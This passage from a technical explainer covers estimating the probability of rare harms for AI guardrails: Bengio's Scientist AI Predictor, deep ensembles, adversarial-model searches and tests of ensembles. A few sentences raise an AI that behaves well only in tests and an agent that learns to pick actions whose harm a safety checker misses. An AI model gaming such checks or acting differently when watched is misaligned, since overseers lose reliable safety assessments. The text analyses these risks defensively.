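The words "for every theory" are essential because a network can have almost no loss on the theories used in training and still badly underestimate a risk. For the pressure vessel, the scores are 0.72 for the sound weld, 0.07 for the worn weld and 0.01 for the cracked weld. Suppose training includes only the first two. The network can then learn Z = 0.79 and give them probabilities of 91.1% and 8.9%, leaving essentially nothing for the cracked weld. The loss is essentially zero on both training theories,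 but the predicted risk of a burst is 0.13% instead of 1.1%. If the network generates its own training theories, training may never include the cracked weld, because the network almost never generates it.

Bengio and colleagues compare this problem to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The network may predict where unseen peaks are from patterns in the ones it has found, but only checking every theory would guarantee that it had found them all.

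One advantage over an ensemble is that the practice theories can come from any source. If the network gives the cracked weld a probability of one in a million and an engineer adds that theory to the training set, the loss on that theory is about 89, which pushes the network strongly towards the correct probability. Bengio and colleagues suggest supplying all existing scientific theories in this way. With a deep ensemble, naming a hypothesis doesn't make any training run arrive at it.

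The network can also find the right theories but give them slightly wrong probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call this "computational uncertainty", because more computation can reduce it without more data. They propose estimating the size of such errors and setting stricter safety thresholds to allow for them. An error estimate based on theories the network has tried may miss the effect of a theory it hasn't tried.

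A theory's low probability can also depend on the language used to describe it. The proposed prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is seven bits longer, the longer one gets 0.8% of their combined posterior mass. In another language, the same theory could be the shorter and more probable of the two. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question.

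Computing the likelihood is another source of error. In a large domain the second network has to estimate it, and it tends to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose consequences are hard to work out. Such a theory could get too little posterior mass even if it is correct. As of their 2025 paper, researchers had tried these methods only on short, specialised theories, with generators much smaller than frontier models.

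### The Scientist AI Predictor

The later design, from the 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, centres on the kind of predictor Bengio described in the 80,000 Hours interview. For a statement y in a context x, this Predictor outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability P(y | x). It can answer directly or average over relevant unobserved statements that a companion network, the Explainer, proposes. In the vessel example, those statements might describe the three possible conditions of the weld.

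The two routes should give the same answer. If the direct answer were 0.13% and the average over weld conditions were 1.1%, the mismatch would show that the direct answer had left something out. The check fails if the Explainer doesn't propose the cracked weld, because both answers could then be 0.13%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier language models already show this kind of consistency without special training. It notes that earlier work found language models breaking simpler rules, such as the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either alone.

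#### What epistemic caution means

Bengio and colleagues define a failure of epistemic caution as a confident answer that the posterior doesn't support. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a question if either of these holds:

- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 but P(y | x) > ρ
- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 but P(y | x) < 1 − ρ

The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment questions that produce such failures tends to zero as training continues.

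At ρ = 0.01, an answer of 0.13% for the vessel is a failure, because the answer is below 0.5% and the posterior probability is above 1%. At ρ = 0.1, the same answer is not a failure, because the posterior probability is below 10%. A developer who tests a finished Predictor at a single level therefore needs to choose a level that suits the decision. An underestimate by less than a factor of two is not a failure at any level.

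The short proof that training produces epistemic caution assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on deployment questions, meaning that as training time t grows, δₜ and the share of questions with an error above δₜ both tend to zero. Every failure at level ρ involves an error of more than ρ/2. Once δₜ is below ρ/2, every failure is therefore among the questions with an error above δₜ, so the share of failures must also tend to zero. The proof depends almost entirely on the convergence assumption, which anyone building the Predictor would have to establish.

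Bengio and colleagues warn that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rarely asked questions. This is a serious problem for rare harms. If the Predictor fails on one question in 100,000, and one question in a million concerns a truly dangerous action, it could fail on every question about a dangerous action. An AI agent that searched for actions the Predictor wrongly approved would make these failures more common, and the paper's analysis does not cover adversarial questions.

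The paper's safety argument requires that questions about harm get a fixed minimum share of the training weight. This makes the Predictor's training less likely to neglect these questions as a group, but one dangerous type of action could still be rare among them.

#### What is proved and what is missing

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even with a guardrail in place. At any point in training,

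probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The paper defines R by grouping untrained Predictors by training loss and taking the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. C is a limit on how much training can raise that fraction. The theorem follows easily from these definitions, but nobody can compute R or C directly.

To explain why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 specific errors to allow the harm. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of making them all would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and a missing hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that they are. A Predictor that ignored the possibility that gradual persuasion harms users could make all 10,000 errors because of that one omission. Bengio and colleagues accept in the appendix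 that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

Much of the system is still a specification. The paper gives requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data but no finished algorithm for doing so, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. LawZero also says the researchers propose experiments to test them.

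### Choosing a method

For networks small enough to train many times, the main trade-off is between training more members and sampling the posterior around each one. Suppose a team has enough compute for 300 training runs, and running a sampling chain from a member triples the compute that member needs. An ensemble of 300 plain members has a 5% chance of missing a basin that 1% of training runs reach, compared with 37% for an ensemble of 100 members with a chain from each.

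The chains are a better use of the money if the harm probability varies widely within a basin, as in the earlier example where every member gave 0.7% and the posterior average was 3.2%. Running chains from a few members first would show whether this is the case.

When people can write down all the plausible hypotheses, applying Bayes' rule to the list takes less compute and is more accurate than any of these methods. The Predictor is not in the table because it isn't ready to use.

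| Smallest posterior mass that matters | Model | Budget | Reasonable choice | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any network that the team can retrain | About 30 training runs | Deep ensemble | Basins that training rarely reaches, and variation within basins |
| 1%, in a separate basin | A network that is cheap to retrain | About 300 training runs | Larger deep ensemble | The same |
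| 1%, within basins already found | Up to about 20 million weights | Two to five times the cost of a small ensemble | Chains started from ensemble members | Other basins |
| 0.1% | Large frozen network with a linear reporter | One computer and trusted labels | Bayesian logistic regression | Anything the network's features don't distinguish |
| 0.1% | A short list of explicit hypotheses | Experts' time | Bayes' rule | Hypotheses that nobody listed |
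| 0.1% | Many short causal theories | A research project | Generative flow network | Theories that training never tries |
| 1% or less | Large network whose features may be inadequate | A few training runs | Targeted search for a harmful hypothesis, or declining the action | Whatever the search doesn't find |

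## Searching directly for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm

Sampling finds a rare hypothesis only by luck. An engineer worried about a particular action can instead search directly for a hypothesis that fits the data well and predicts that the action will cause harm. This can take far less computation than hundreds of training runs. Deciding how seriously to take a hypothesis found this way is harder than finding it.

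### Where to look

In the original pump example, a posterior sampler would pick the hidden fault in 1% of draws. A sampler that picked hypotheses in proportion to posterior mass times harm probability would pick it in about 83%, and squaring the products first would raise that to 98%. Sampling at a low temperature has the same sharpening effect. Bengio and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to find a cautious but plausible theory quickly enough to check each action as it comes up, which is one of their open problems.

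With a neural network, the search has four steps:

1. Take a trained network and record its total loss on the training data, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to all the correct answers together.
2. Continue training on the same data, but also reward a high harm probability for the action in question.
3. When the harm probability is high, measure how far the total loss has risen.
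4. Decide whether a network that fits that much worse is still plausible.

Suppose the water utility has trained a network on 10,000 past updates, and the network gives the new update a 0.2% chance of stopping the pumps. The search then produces a second network that gives a 90% chance and whose total loss on the past updates is 3 higher. The data are e³, or about 20, times less probable under the second network than under the original, which is not enough to dismiss it. If the loss were 30 higher, the factor would be about ten trillion.

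An older method, predictive normalised maximum likelihood, is very similar. *Deep pNML* (2019) applies it to neural networks by adding the new case to the training data with each possible label in turn. For each label, it refits the network and records the probability that the refitted network gives to that label. It then divides each recorded probability by their total. If the pump network gave the added label a probability of 0.9 for "stoppage" and 0.999 for "no stoppage", the method would give a stoppage a probability of 0.9/1.899, or 47%. According to *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (2020), this should produce more cautious answers on unfamiliar inputs than letting one network extrapolate.

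The new case counts as only one example. A network that initially gives harm a probability of 0.2% can reduce its loss on that example by at most ln 500, or about 6.2, so refitting can't raise the loss on the other data by more than that. But the refitted network's 47% is not a posterior probability, because it ignores the prior and would be the same whether the loss on the other data had risen by 0.1 or by 6.

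Some versions avoid retraining. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a formula for refitting only the last layer, and *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) uses the curvature of the loss to calculate how much a prediction would change if an adversary added one data point. Both save a lot of computation, but neither can find a hypothesis that requires large changes throughout the network.

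### Adversarial models

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, turned this kind of search into a general way to estimate uncertainty. They call a network an adversarial model if it fits the data nearly as well as a reference network but makes a very different prediction for the case in question. To find one, they look for a change δ to the reference weights w that solves:

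maximise d( p(y | x, w), p(y | x, w + δ) )

subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w + δ | D) ≤ γ

Here d measures the difference between two predictions, and γ is the largest allowed drop in log posterior density. The algorithm enforces this limit with a penalty that grows during the search, so the network can pass through settings that fit badly early on, as long as it fits well again by the end.

Searches that maximised the difference kept finding similar networks, many of which had only become more confident in the original answer. The researchers therefore ran a separate search for each class, pushing the network to predict that class, but a search for harm needs only one target.

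In a small example with three clusters of 21 points, networks classified a point outside the clusters. None of the 50 networks in a deep ensemble assigned it to one particular class of the three, although networks that did so could fit the training data well. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the direct search both found such networks.

They also measured how well each method's uncertainty separated ordinary images from unfamiliar or difficult ones, and correct answers from mistakes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

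| Task | Single network | Ensemble of 10 | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits against letters | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Handwritten digits against Omniglot characters | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Photographs against unfamiliar objects | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| Photographs against unusually difficult ones | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Correct answers against mistakes | 0.867 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

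On photographs, the search changed only the last layer. It did much better on the unfamiliar objects than an ensemble of ten retrained last layers, which had the same weights to adjust and scored 0.562. Some of the search's advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose its settings using the same unfamiliar and difficult photographs.

The search took about 45 GPU-seconds per photograph, with up to a thousand classes to try. Training one more ensemble member would have taken more computation than running the search on every image in both special photograph sets. But the search must start again for each new case, so an ensemble takes less computation for millions of routine decisions.

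*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) applies a related idea to language models. The method steers a model towards answers with different meanings, then corrects for the steering. It only explores answers from one set of weights, so it can't find a hypothesis that would need different weights.

### Sets of near-equally good models

A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within some margin of the best model's. Searching for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm is in effect searching this set for the model that assigns harm the highest probability.

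According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list every plausible hypothesis for some simple models, such as decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input. An engineer can then read the highest harm probability from the list without having to search for it.

For neural networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) says that finding the exact set of good models is generally intractable, and that a collection of trained networks contains only the good models that the chosen training procedures can reach. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends sampling with dropout to produce many good models, because it takes much less computation than retraining or deliberately perturbing the weights. But a larger collection helps find a rare hypothesis only if the sampling method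 can produce that hypothesis. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) distinguishes sampling from search-based methods, which optimise for a chosen property among the good models. People have used search-based methods to find less discriminatory models, and could also use them to find models that predict a high probability of harm.

Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* that ordinary ensemble members cluster near the best fit. To counter this, they initialise each member to give almost all its probability to one class, with different members favouring different classes. They stop training each member when its likelihood reaches a set fraction of the best network's. With two classes, "harm" and "no harm", half the members would start out predicting harm with near certainty, and training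 would change their predictions only until they reached the required likelihood.

The method in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) requires no retraining, which makes it practical for very large models. It adds the same constant to a trained network's raw score for one class on every input, until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. Because the constant is the same for every input, the training data limit how much the prediction for a new input can change. Suppose a network gives a 1% harm probability to each of 10,000 training cases, 100 of which ended in harm, and 0.1% to a new action. If the likelihood may fall to a hundredth of its original value, the method can raise the 0.1% only to 0.13%. Another network could fit the same data just as well and give the new action a 90% harm probability.

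Other researchers treat disagreement within the set as a problem to fix. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose, among other things, correcting training labels that none of the good models can predict. This may suit decisions that must be consistent. But if the utility had only one record of an unexplained pump failure, the good models might all fail to predict it, and correcting its label would erase the only evidence of the hidden fault.

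### Training members to disagree

Engineers with a batch of unlabelled cases like those they expect to face can look for alternative hypotheses about the whole batch at once. The idea dates back at least to *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity* (2009), whose method rewards ensemble members for differing on unlabelled examples.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, apply it to neural networks. In one set of chest X-rays they describe, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it, so a network trained on these images can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. They train several output heads on a shared network. Each head must fit the labelled data, but the heads' predictions on the unlabelled cases should be as statistically independent as possible. Training the heads to give opposite answers wouldn't be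 enough, because one head could reverse another's output while relying on the same features.

People then label a few of the cases on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that does best on them. In experiments where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly throughout training, this method with 4 new labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. The utility could similarly try a few disputed updates on a test bench.

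The method is less suited to rare harms. A head that never predicts harm satisfies the disagreement objective perfectly, because its predictions carry no information about the other heads' answers. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues optionally push each head towards a chosen mix of answers. If the mix is 1% harm, every head must predict harm in some cases, but nothing guides it towards the dangerous ones.

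Too much disagreement between networks also causes false alarms. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) therefore presents a method for training networks to disagree on the unfamiliar cases in an unlabelled batch but agree on the familiar ones.

### Correcting for a biased search

Simply counting the harmful hypotheses that such a search finds would exaggerate the risk. Importance sampling corrects for this by drawing hypotheses from a proposal distribution q and weighting each one by p(h | D)/q(h).

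If a hypothesis has a posterior mass of 0.0001, plain sampling needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, and about a million to estimate its mass with a standard error of 10% of that mass. Sampling from a proposal distribution with known probabilities can reduce these numbers. If the proposal picks the hypothesis half the time, each of those draws has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and every other draw contributes zero to the estimate. The expected average is 0.0001, the correct value. The standard deviation of one draw's contribution is also 0.0001, so 100 draws give a standard error of 0.00001, or 10% of the mass.

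If we already knew the mass of that hypothesis, we wouldn't need to estimate it. The method is useful when many hypotheses predict harm and we can calculate the weight of each but can't list them all. For neural networks, both parts of the weight are hard to calculate.

Computing the posterior density p requires the denominator in Bayes' rule. One can estimate the denominator from the same draws, but only if the proposal also covers the ordinary networks that have most of the posterior mass.

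The proposal density q is also hard to calculate, because an optimiser doesn't report the probability of producing the network it found. Drawing from a normal distribution around that network gives a known density, but in a high-dimensional space even a small mismatch with the posterior makes the estimate unreliable. If the posterior is normal and the proposal is 1% too wide in each of a million directions, the variance of the importance weights is about 10⁸⁴ times the square of their average, so a few draws would dominate the estimate.

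Schweighofer and colleagues prove that, with N draws, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the proposal gives enough density to every region where posterior density times disagreement is large. In practice, they use every network that the searches visit and weight each one only by how well it fits, which they acknowledge may introduce bias. For example, if the searches visited ten nearly identical networks that predicted harm and one that did not, and all eleven fit equally well, the hypothesis that predicts harm would get ten-elevenths of the weight regardless of its posterior mass.

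The weights also depend on a temperature that the researchers tuned, which was 0.001 in the handwriting tests. If the loss is the average per image, as in their algorithm, a network whose loss is 0.001 higher gets a weight e times smaller. Over 60,000 training images, its total loss would be 60 higher, so its posterior weight would be e⁶⁰ times smaller. The researchers' weights can help detect unfamiliar images, but they aren't estimates of posterior mass.

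### How plausible is the network that the search found?

#### The loss gap

The first check is how much worse the network fits the training data in total, rather than per example. Even a rise of 0.001 in the average loss adds up to 10 over 10,000 examples, which makes the data about 22,000 times less probable. Schweighofer and colleagues' algorithm also estimates the loss from small batches, and they warn that a network may meet the loss limit on a batch but exceed it on the full training set. Anyone using such a search should recompute the loss on all the data at the end.

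Within one basin, the gap translates fairly directly into posterior mass. If the posterior there is roughly normal and the log-odds of harm are roughly linear in the weights, the share of the basin's mass beyond a given level of log-odds is Φ(−√(2g)). Here g is the smallest drop in log posterior density (fit and prior together) at which the log-odds can reach that level, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the earlier basin, where the log-odds had a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, a harm probability of one half (log-odds of 0) is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So g is 2.5²/2, or about 3.1, and 0.6% of the mass lies beyond that level.

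If a network is in a separate basin, the basin's posterior mass depends on both the gap and how much of the prior the basin contains.

#### Description length and volume

For explicit theories, the description-length prior that Bengio proposes supplies the missing factor. If a theory that predicts harm needs five more bits than its rival and its loss is 3 higher, its posterior odds against the rival are 2⁻⁵ × e⁻³, or about 1 to 640.

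For networks, the closest equivalent is the volume of weight space that produces nearly the same behaviour. If random starting weights fall in that region with probability V, describing the behaviour takes roughly −log₂ V bits. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates V by moving away from a trained network's weights in many random directions and measuring how far each move can go before the network's predictions change by more than a set amount. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate for V was about one in 10^360,000,000.

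The simplest version of this estimate is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of the volume lies along a few very long directions that random sampling rarely finds. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate with importance sampling, which uses information from the optimiser to sample the long directions more often. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so they treat the result as a lower limit. They don't know how close it is to the true volume.

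Lower bounds on the volumes of two hypotheses are of little help in comparing them, because they don't bound the ratio of the volumes. An error of one part in a million in the exponent of Pythia's estimated volume would change the estimate by 360 orders of magnitude, while a change of one order of magnitude is enough to move a hypothesis from 1% of the probability mass to 10%.

The method also counts only networks connected to the original by a straight line that stays within the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that this underestimates the true volume, and that random directions can line up with flat directions and make a small basin look large.

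The estimates may still help identify contrived hypotheses. Scherlis and Belrose compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit the training data but do badly on other images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, even when they measured it on images that both networks handled equally well. A search also trains networks for an unusual extra goal, so an unusually small volume would be a reason for suspicion, though not proof, because a correct hypothesis about a rare fault may be complicated too.

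### When the search can raise an alarm about anything

A large network can usually memorise one more example, even one with an absurd label. It may therefore learn to predict harm from a routine action by treating that action as a special case, while fitting its training data almost as well as before. If the utility counted every such network as plausible, the search would block every action, which is the paralysis that critics of cautious bounds expect.

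One safeguard is to run the same search on actions that people know to be harmless. If the search raises the loss by 3 for the new update and by 2 to 5 for a hundred routine updates, the result means very little. If it raises the loss by at least 40 for every routine update, the new one is worth inspecting. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier of cats and dogs. The search could barely change the classifier's answer for an ordinary cat or dog, but changed it greatly for a lion.

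The lion, however, is only unfamiliar to the classifier. The comparison with routine actions will also make a new but harmless action look suspicious. It helps to check the other predictions of the network found by the search. If the network has learned about a real fault in one pump component, it should also predict harm from other updates that affect that component. If it predicts harm from one update but not from any close variant, it has probably just memorised an exception.

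The loss gap doesn't help us judge hypotheses that the data can't distinguish, such as the earlier hypothesis that an AI system behaves well only in tests. A search could find that hypothesis in one run, while a large ensemble might never contain it. But the gap would be zero, so we could judge how plausible the hypothesis is only from the prior.

### When the search misses the danger

The search can also miss a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm. It starts from an existing network and moves in small steps, so it may never reach another basin. Starting one search from each member of an ensemble explores a wider range of hypotheses than repeating the search from a single network, but all the members may still be far from the hypothesis that predicts harm.

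A failed search also puts no upper limit on the posterior mass of hypotheses that predict harm, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find such a hypothesis if one existed. A set of posterior draws that all predict safety does give an upper limit.

Logistic-regression reporters are an exception, because both their training loss and the negative logarithm of their harm probability are convex functions of the weights. The search therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. If the best solution raises the loss by 30, any other weights that predict as much harm must raise it by at least 30. This guarantee covers only hypotheses that the reporter can express.

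As with the Scientist AI Predictor, missed hypotheses are more dangerous when an AI agent chooses the actions. If training rewards the agent for actions that pass the search, the agent may learn to favour actions whose harm the search fails to detect. Bengio and colleagues list such loopholes among their open problems.

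## Testing an ensemble before relying on it

No theorem covers large networks trained in the ordinary way, so anyone who wants to rely on an ensemble has to test it. The five tests below progress from small problems with known answers to the conditions in which the ensemble will be used. The first three use small models or public benchmarks and can rule out a bad training recipe, while the last two measure the finished ensemble.

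### Planting a hypothesis of known mass

A computer can calculate the exact posterior for some problems. Bayes' rule is enough for a short list of explicit hypotheses, and there are exact formulas for Gaussian processes and for linear models with normal noise.

The tester sets up a test problem in which a hypothesis predicting harm has a chosen posterior mass, then trains many members with the recipe intended for the real ensemble and counts how many end at that hypothesis. In a linear model, the hypothesis can be a region of weights. For example, if the posterior for an action's harm score is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weights that give a score above 2.33 have 1% of the posterior mass.

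If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1%, about three of 300 training runs should reach it. Observing three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9% for the true rate, so training might still reach the hypothesis a fifth as often as it should, or nearly three times as often. Observing none is more informative, because that would happen 5% of the time if the true rate were 1% and 74% of the time if it were 0.1%.

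It makes sense to start with a planted hypothesis that should have a probability of 10%. If 30 of 300 trained models show it, the rate at which the training recipe produces it is probably between about 7% and 14%. If a recipe fails this test, there is no need to try it on a 1% hypothesis.

A good test also covers two reasons a planted hypothesis can have only 1% of the posterior mass. In the first case, it fits the data as well as its rival but has a lower prior. In the second, the priors are equal but the planted hypothesis has a higher total loss, by ln 99, or about 4.6. Over 10,000 examples, that is a difference of less than 0.0005 per example, but training that always reaches the lowest loss will never end at the planted hypothesis.

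Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, did the equivalent for linear regression with algebra instead of counting. Their results for the simplest recipes match the earlier one-weight model. They also found a limit on recipes that give each member its own prior draw but add no fresh noise to the targets. If such an ensemble has the right mean, its expected divergence from the posterior is at least

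½ Σᵢ ln[ (1 + Tγ̄) / (1 + Tγᵢ) ]

where T is the number of data points, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, and γ̄ is the average ratio. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. With two directions and 100 data points, ratios of 1.9 and 0.1 give a minimum of 0.79, whereas two ratios of 1 give a minimum of zero. A test problem with equal ratios in every direction could therefore pass a recipe that fails on real data.

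Passing this test shows only that the recipe can find a hypothesis of that mass in a small problem. Large networks have basins that linear models don't, and nobody can plant a hypothesis of known mass in a large network.

### Scoring joint predictions

Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both have a 1/2 chance of landing heads on a single toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1/1024 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other. Scoring a method's predictions for all ten tosses together can show whether it captures this difference, but scoring them one at a time can't.

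For an ensemble of M members, the joint prediction for ten cases is

p(y₁, …, y₁₀) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y₁ | x₁, θₘ) × … × p(y₁₀ | x₁₀, θₘ)

To find the probability of a sequence of outcomes, the tester has to multiply each member's probabilities for the individual outcomes before averaging across members. If half the members are certain that every coin flip will land heads and half are certain of tails, this order gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/2. Averaging first would give 1/1024 and lose the information that the members disagree.

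#### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark based on this idea. A randomly drawn network with two hidden layers of 50 units generates yes-or-no labels for points on a plane. The method under test trains on 1 to 1,000 of these points, at one of three noise levels, and then predicts new labels, one or ten at a time. The score is the average of log(p/p̂), where p and p̂ are the probabilities that the generating network and the method, respectively, assign to the labels. Because the problems come from a known distribution, exact Bayesian inference would get the best possible expected score, although nobody can carry it out here.

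| Method | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods' one-label scores are nearly equal, so those scores alone would hide how much the choice of method matters. On ten labels together, the ordinary ensemble is barely better than a single network, which can only treat the labels as independent. The ensemble's members therefore disagreed too little to represent the uncertainty that remained after training. Osband and colleagues tried ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members. Larger ones did better, but beyond ten members the improvement was within the margin of error.

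Prior functions made a much larger difference. Like the extra random functions that He and colleagues add to each member, they stay fixed during training, so members keep their initial differences wherever the data don't correct them. The comparison favors this method, though, because the researchers drew the prior functions from the same process that generated the labels, and nobody knows that process in a real problem. The benefit also appeared mainly with small training sets.

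The researchers then used the same methods to choose among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, over 50,000 steps. Total reward was closely related to the ten-label score but not significantly related to the one-label score. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives theoretical reasons to expect this for a broad class of decision problems.

#### Epistemic neural networks

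Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a method with a small one-label loss can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. They also prove that a small joint loss guarantees nearly optimal expected reward in any decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1. This guarantee gives limited protection against rare disasters. If a disaster scores 0 and everything else scores close to 1, a decision within 0.01 of the optimum can carry an extra 1% risk of disaster.

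Their paper also introduces the epinet, a small network added to a large trained one. It takes the large network's internal features and a random vector z, and each value of z gives a different prediction, as if from a different ensemble member. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers compared the epinet with ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 image classifiers. The ensembles' joint predictions improved with size, but the epinet's were better than those of the 100-classifier ensemble, and it used fewer parameters in total than two of the classifiers.

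Other researchers have since used the testbed and epinets. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses the testbed to score approximations that put a normal distribution around one trained network. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) and *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) use epinets to help choose which examples to label. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) adds epinets to generative flow networks, the hypothesis generators described earlier.

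#### Choosing the test cases

Ten random photographs are usually barely related, so knowing the label of one hardly helps predict the others. The joint score then reduces to the sum of ten single scores. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) found this problem even in logistic regression. With five or more input dimensions, scoring 10,000 random inputs together could not clearly separate the best possible predictor from one that always answered 50%.

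Osband and colleagues' remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills the batch of ten with repeats of those two. On ten real datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs, the tuned methods were statistically indistinguishable on single labels but differed greatly on these batches. The methods ranked much as they had on the artificial testbed, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers warn that a method could do well on pairs and still do badly on larger sets of different inputs.

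Choosing the inputs deliberately is better for rare harms. Two updates that affect the same pump component belong in one batch, because a hidden fault in that component would make both dangerous.

Joint scores have a further weakness when the hypothesis is rare. Suppose a hypothesis with 1% of the mass makes harm certain in all ten cases, and harm is otherwise impossible. The correct joint prediction has an average loss of 0.056, while a method that gives each case an independent 1% chance of harm has an average loss of 0.560. About 82% of that gap comes from the one test problem in a hundred in which the rare hypothesis is true. The testbed draws ten problems for each setting, so 90% of the time it would include no problem in which the rare hypothesis is true.

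Importance sampling is easy because the tester controls the generator. Half the problems can come from the rare hypothesis, each with a weight of 0.02, and half from the other hypotheses, each with a weight of 1.98.

### Comparing the tails with a sampled posterior

The next test uses real data and a version of the real model scaled down enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampler should first pass the planted-hypothesis test, because its chains can miss basins, as the disagreement between chains in the large image experiments suggested. If the sampler can't find a planted hypothesis, it isn't a useful reference for judging whether an ensemble has found the real ones.

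Agreement and total variation barely change when an ensemble misses a 1% hypothesis, so the comparison needs measures that focus on low-probability predictions. The first measure uses test inputs for which between 1% and 5% of the sampled networks predict harm, and compares that share with the share of ensemble members that predict harm. Small networks are quick to train, so the tester can train several hundred members for this comparison. If 2% of samples but only 0.4% of members predict harm, the training recipe produces such warnings a fifth as often as it should. The second measure is the ratio between the ensemble's and the reference's average harm probabilities on inputs where the reference probability is low. This ratio would reveal the ninefold error in the earlier pressure-vessel example.

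One favourable comparison is weak evidence that an ensemble is reliable, because the result can change from one dataset to another. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared ten methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with at most 50 hidden units. The ensemble's uncertainty was good on a task where its members reached dissimilar solutions and poor on one where they reached similar solutions.

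Larger networks also tend to disagree less, so an ensemble of small networks may pass the test when the full-size ensemble would fail. Repeating the comparison at two or three network sizes helps detect this. If the share of ensemble members giving rare warnings falls as the networks grow, but the share of posterior samples giving them doesn't, the full-size ensemble will probably do even worse.

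### Checking low predictions against outcomes

The fourth test needs no posterior. The tester collects cases to which the finished ensemble gave a harm probability below 0.001 and counts how many led to harm. The cases must not come from the training data.

By the zero-count formula, about 3,000 cases with no harms support a harm rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence. The same conclusion takes about 4,700 cases if one harm occurs and about 6,300 if two do. These figures hold only if the cases are independent, so 3,000 updates to one pump in the same week would be much weaker evidence.

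The result applies to the group as a whole. Suppose one low-scored case in a hundred belongs to a type that causes harm 5% of the time, and the others never cause harm. The group's rate of harm is then 0.0005, which is below 0.001 as claimed, and 22% of samples of 3,000 would contain no harm. But the ensemble's prediction for the dangerous type is at least fifty times too low.

#### Why the usual scores can mislead

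Researchers often report expected calibration error instead. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If an ensemble predicts 0.001 for the dangerous 1% of cases when their true rate is 0.1, and is perfect otherwise, its calibration error is only about 0.001. The methods in the Neural Testbed had calibration errors of about 0.08, so a hundredfold underestimate in the dangerous cases would barely change the score.

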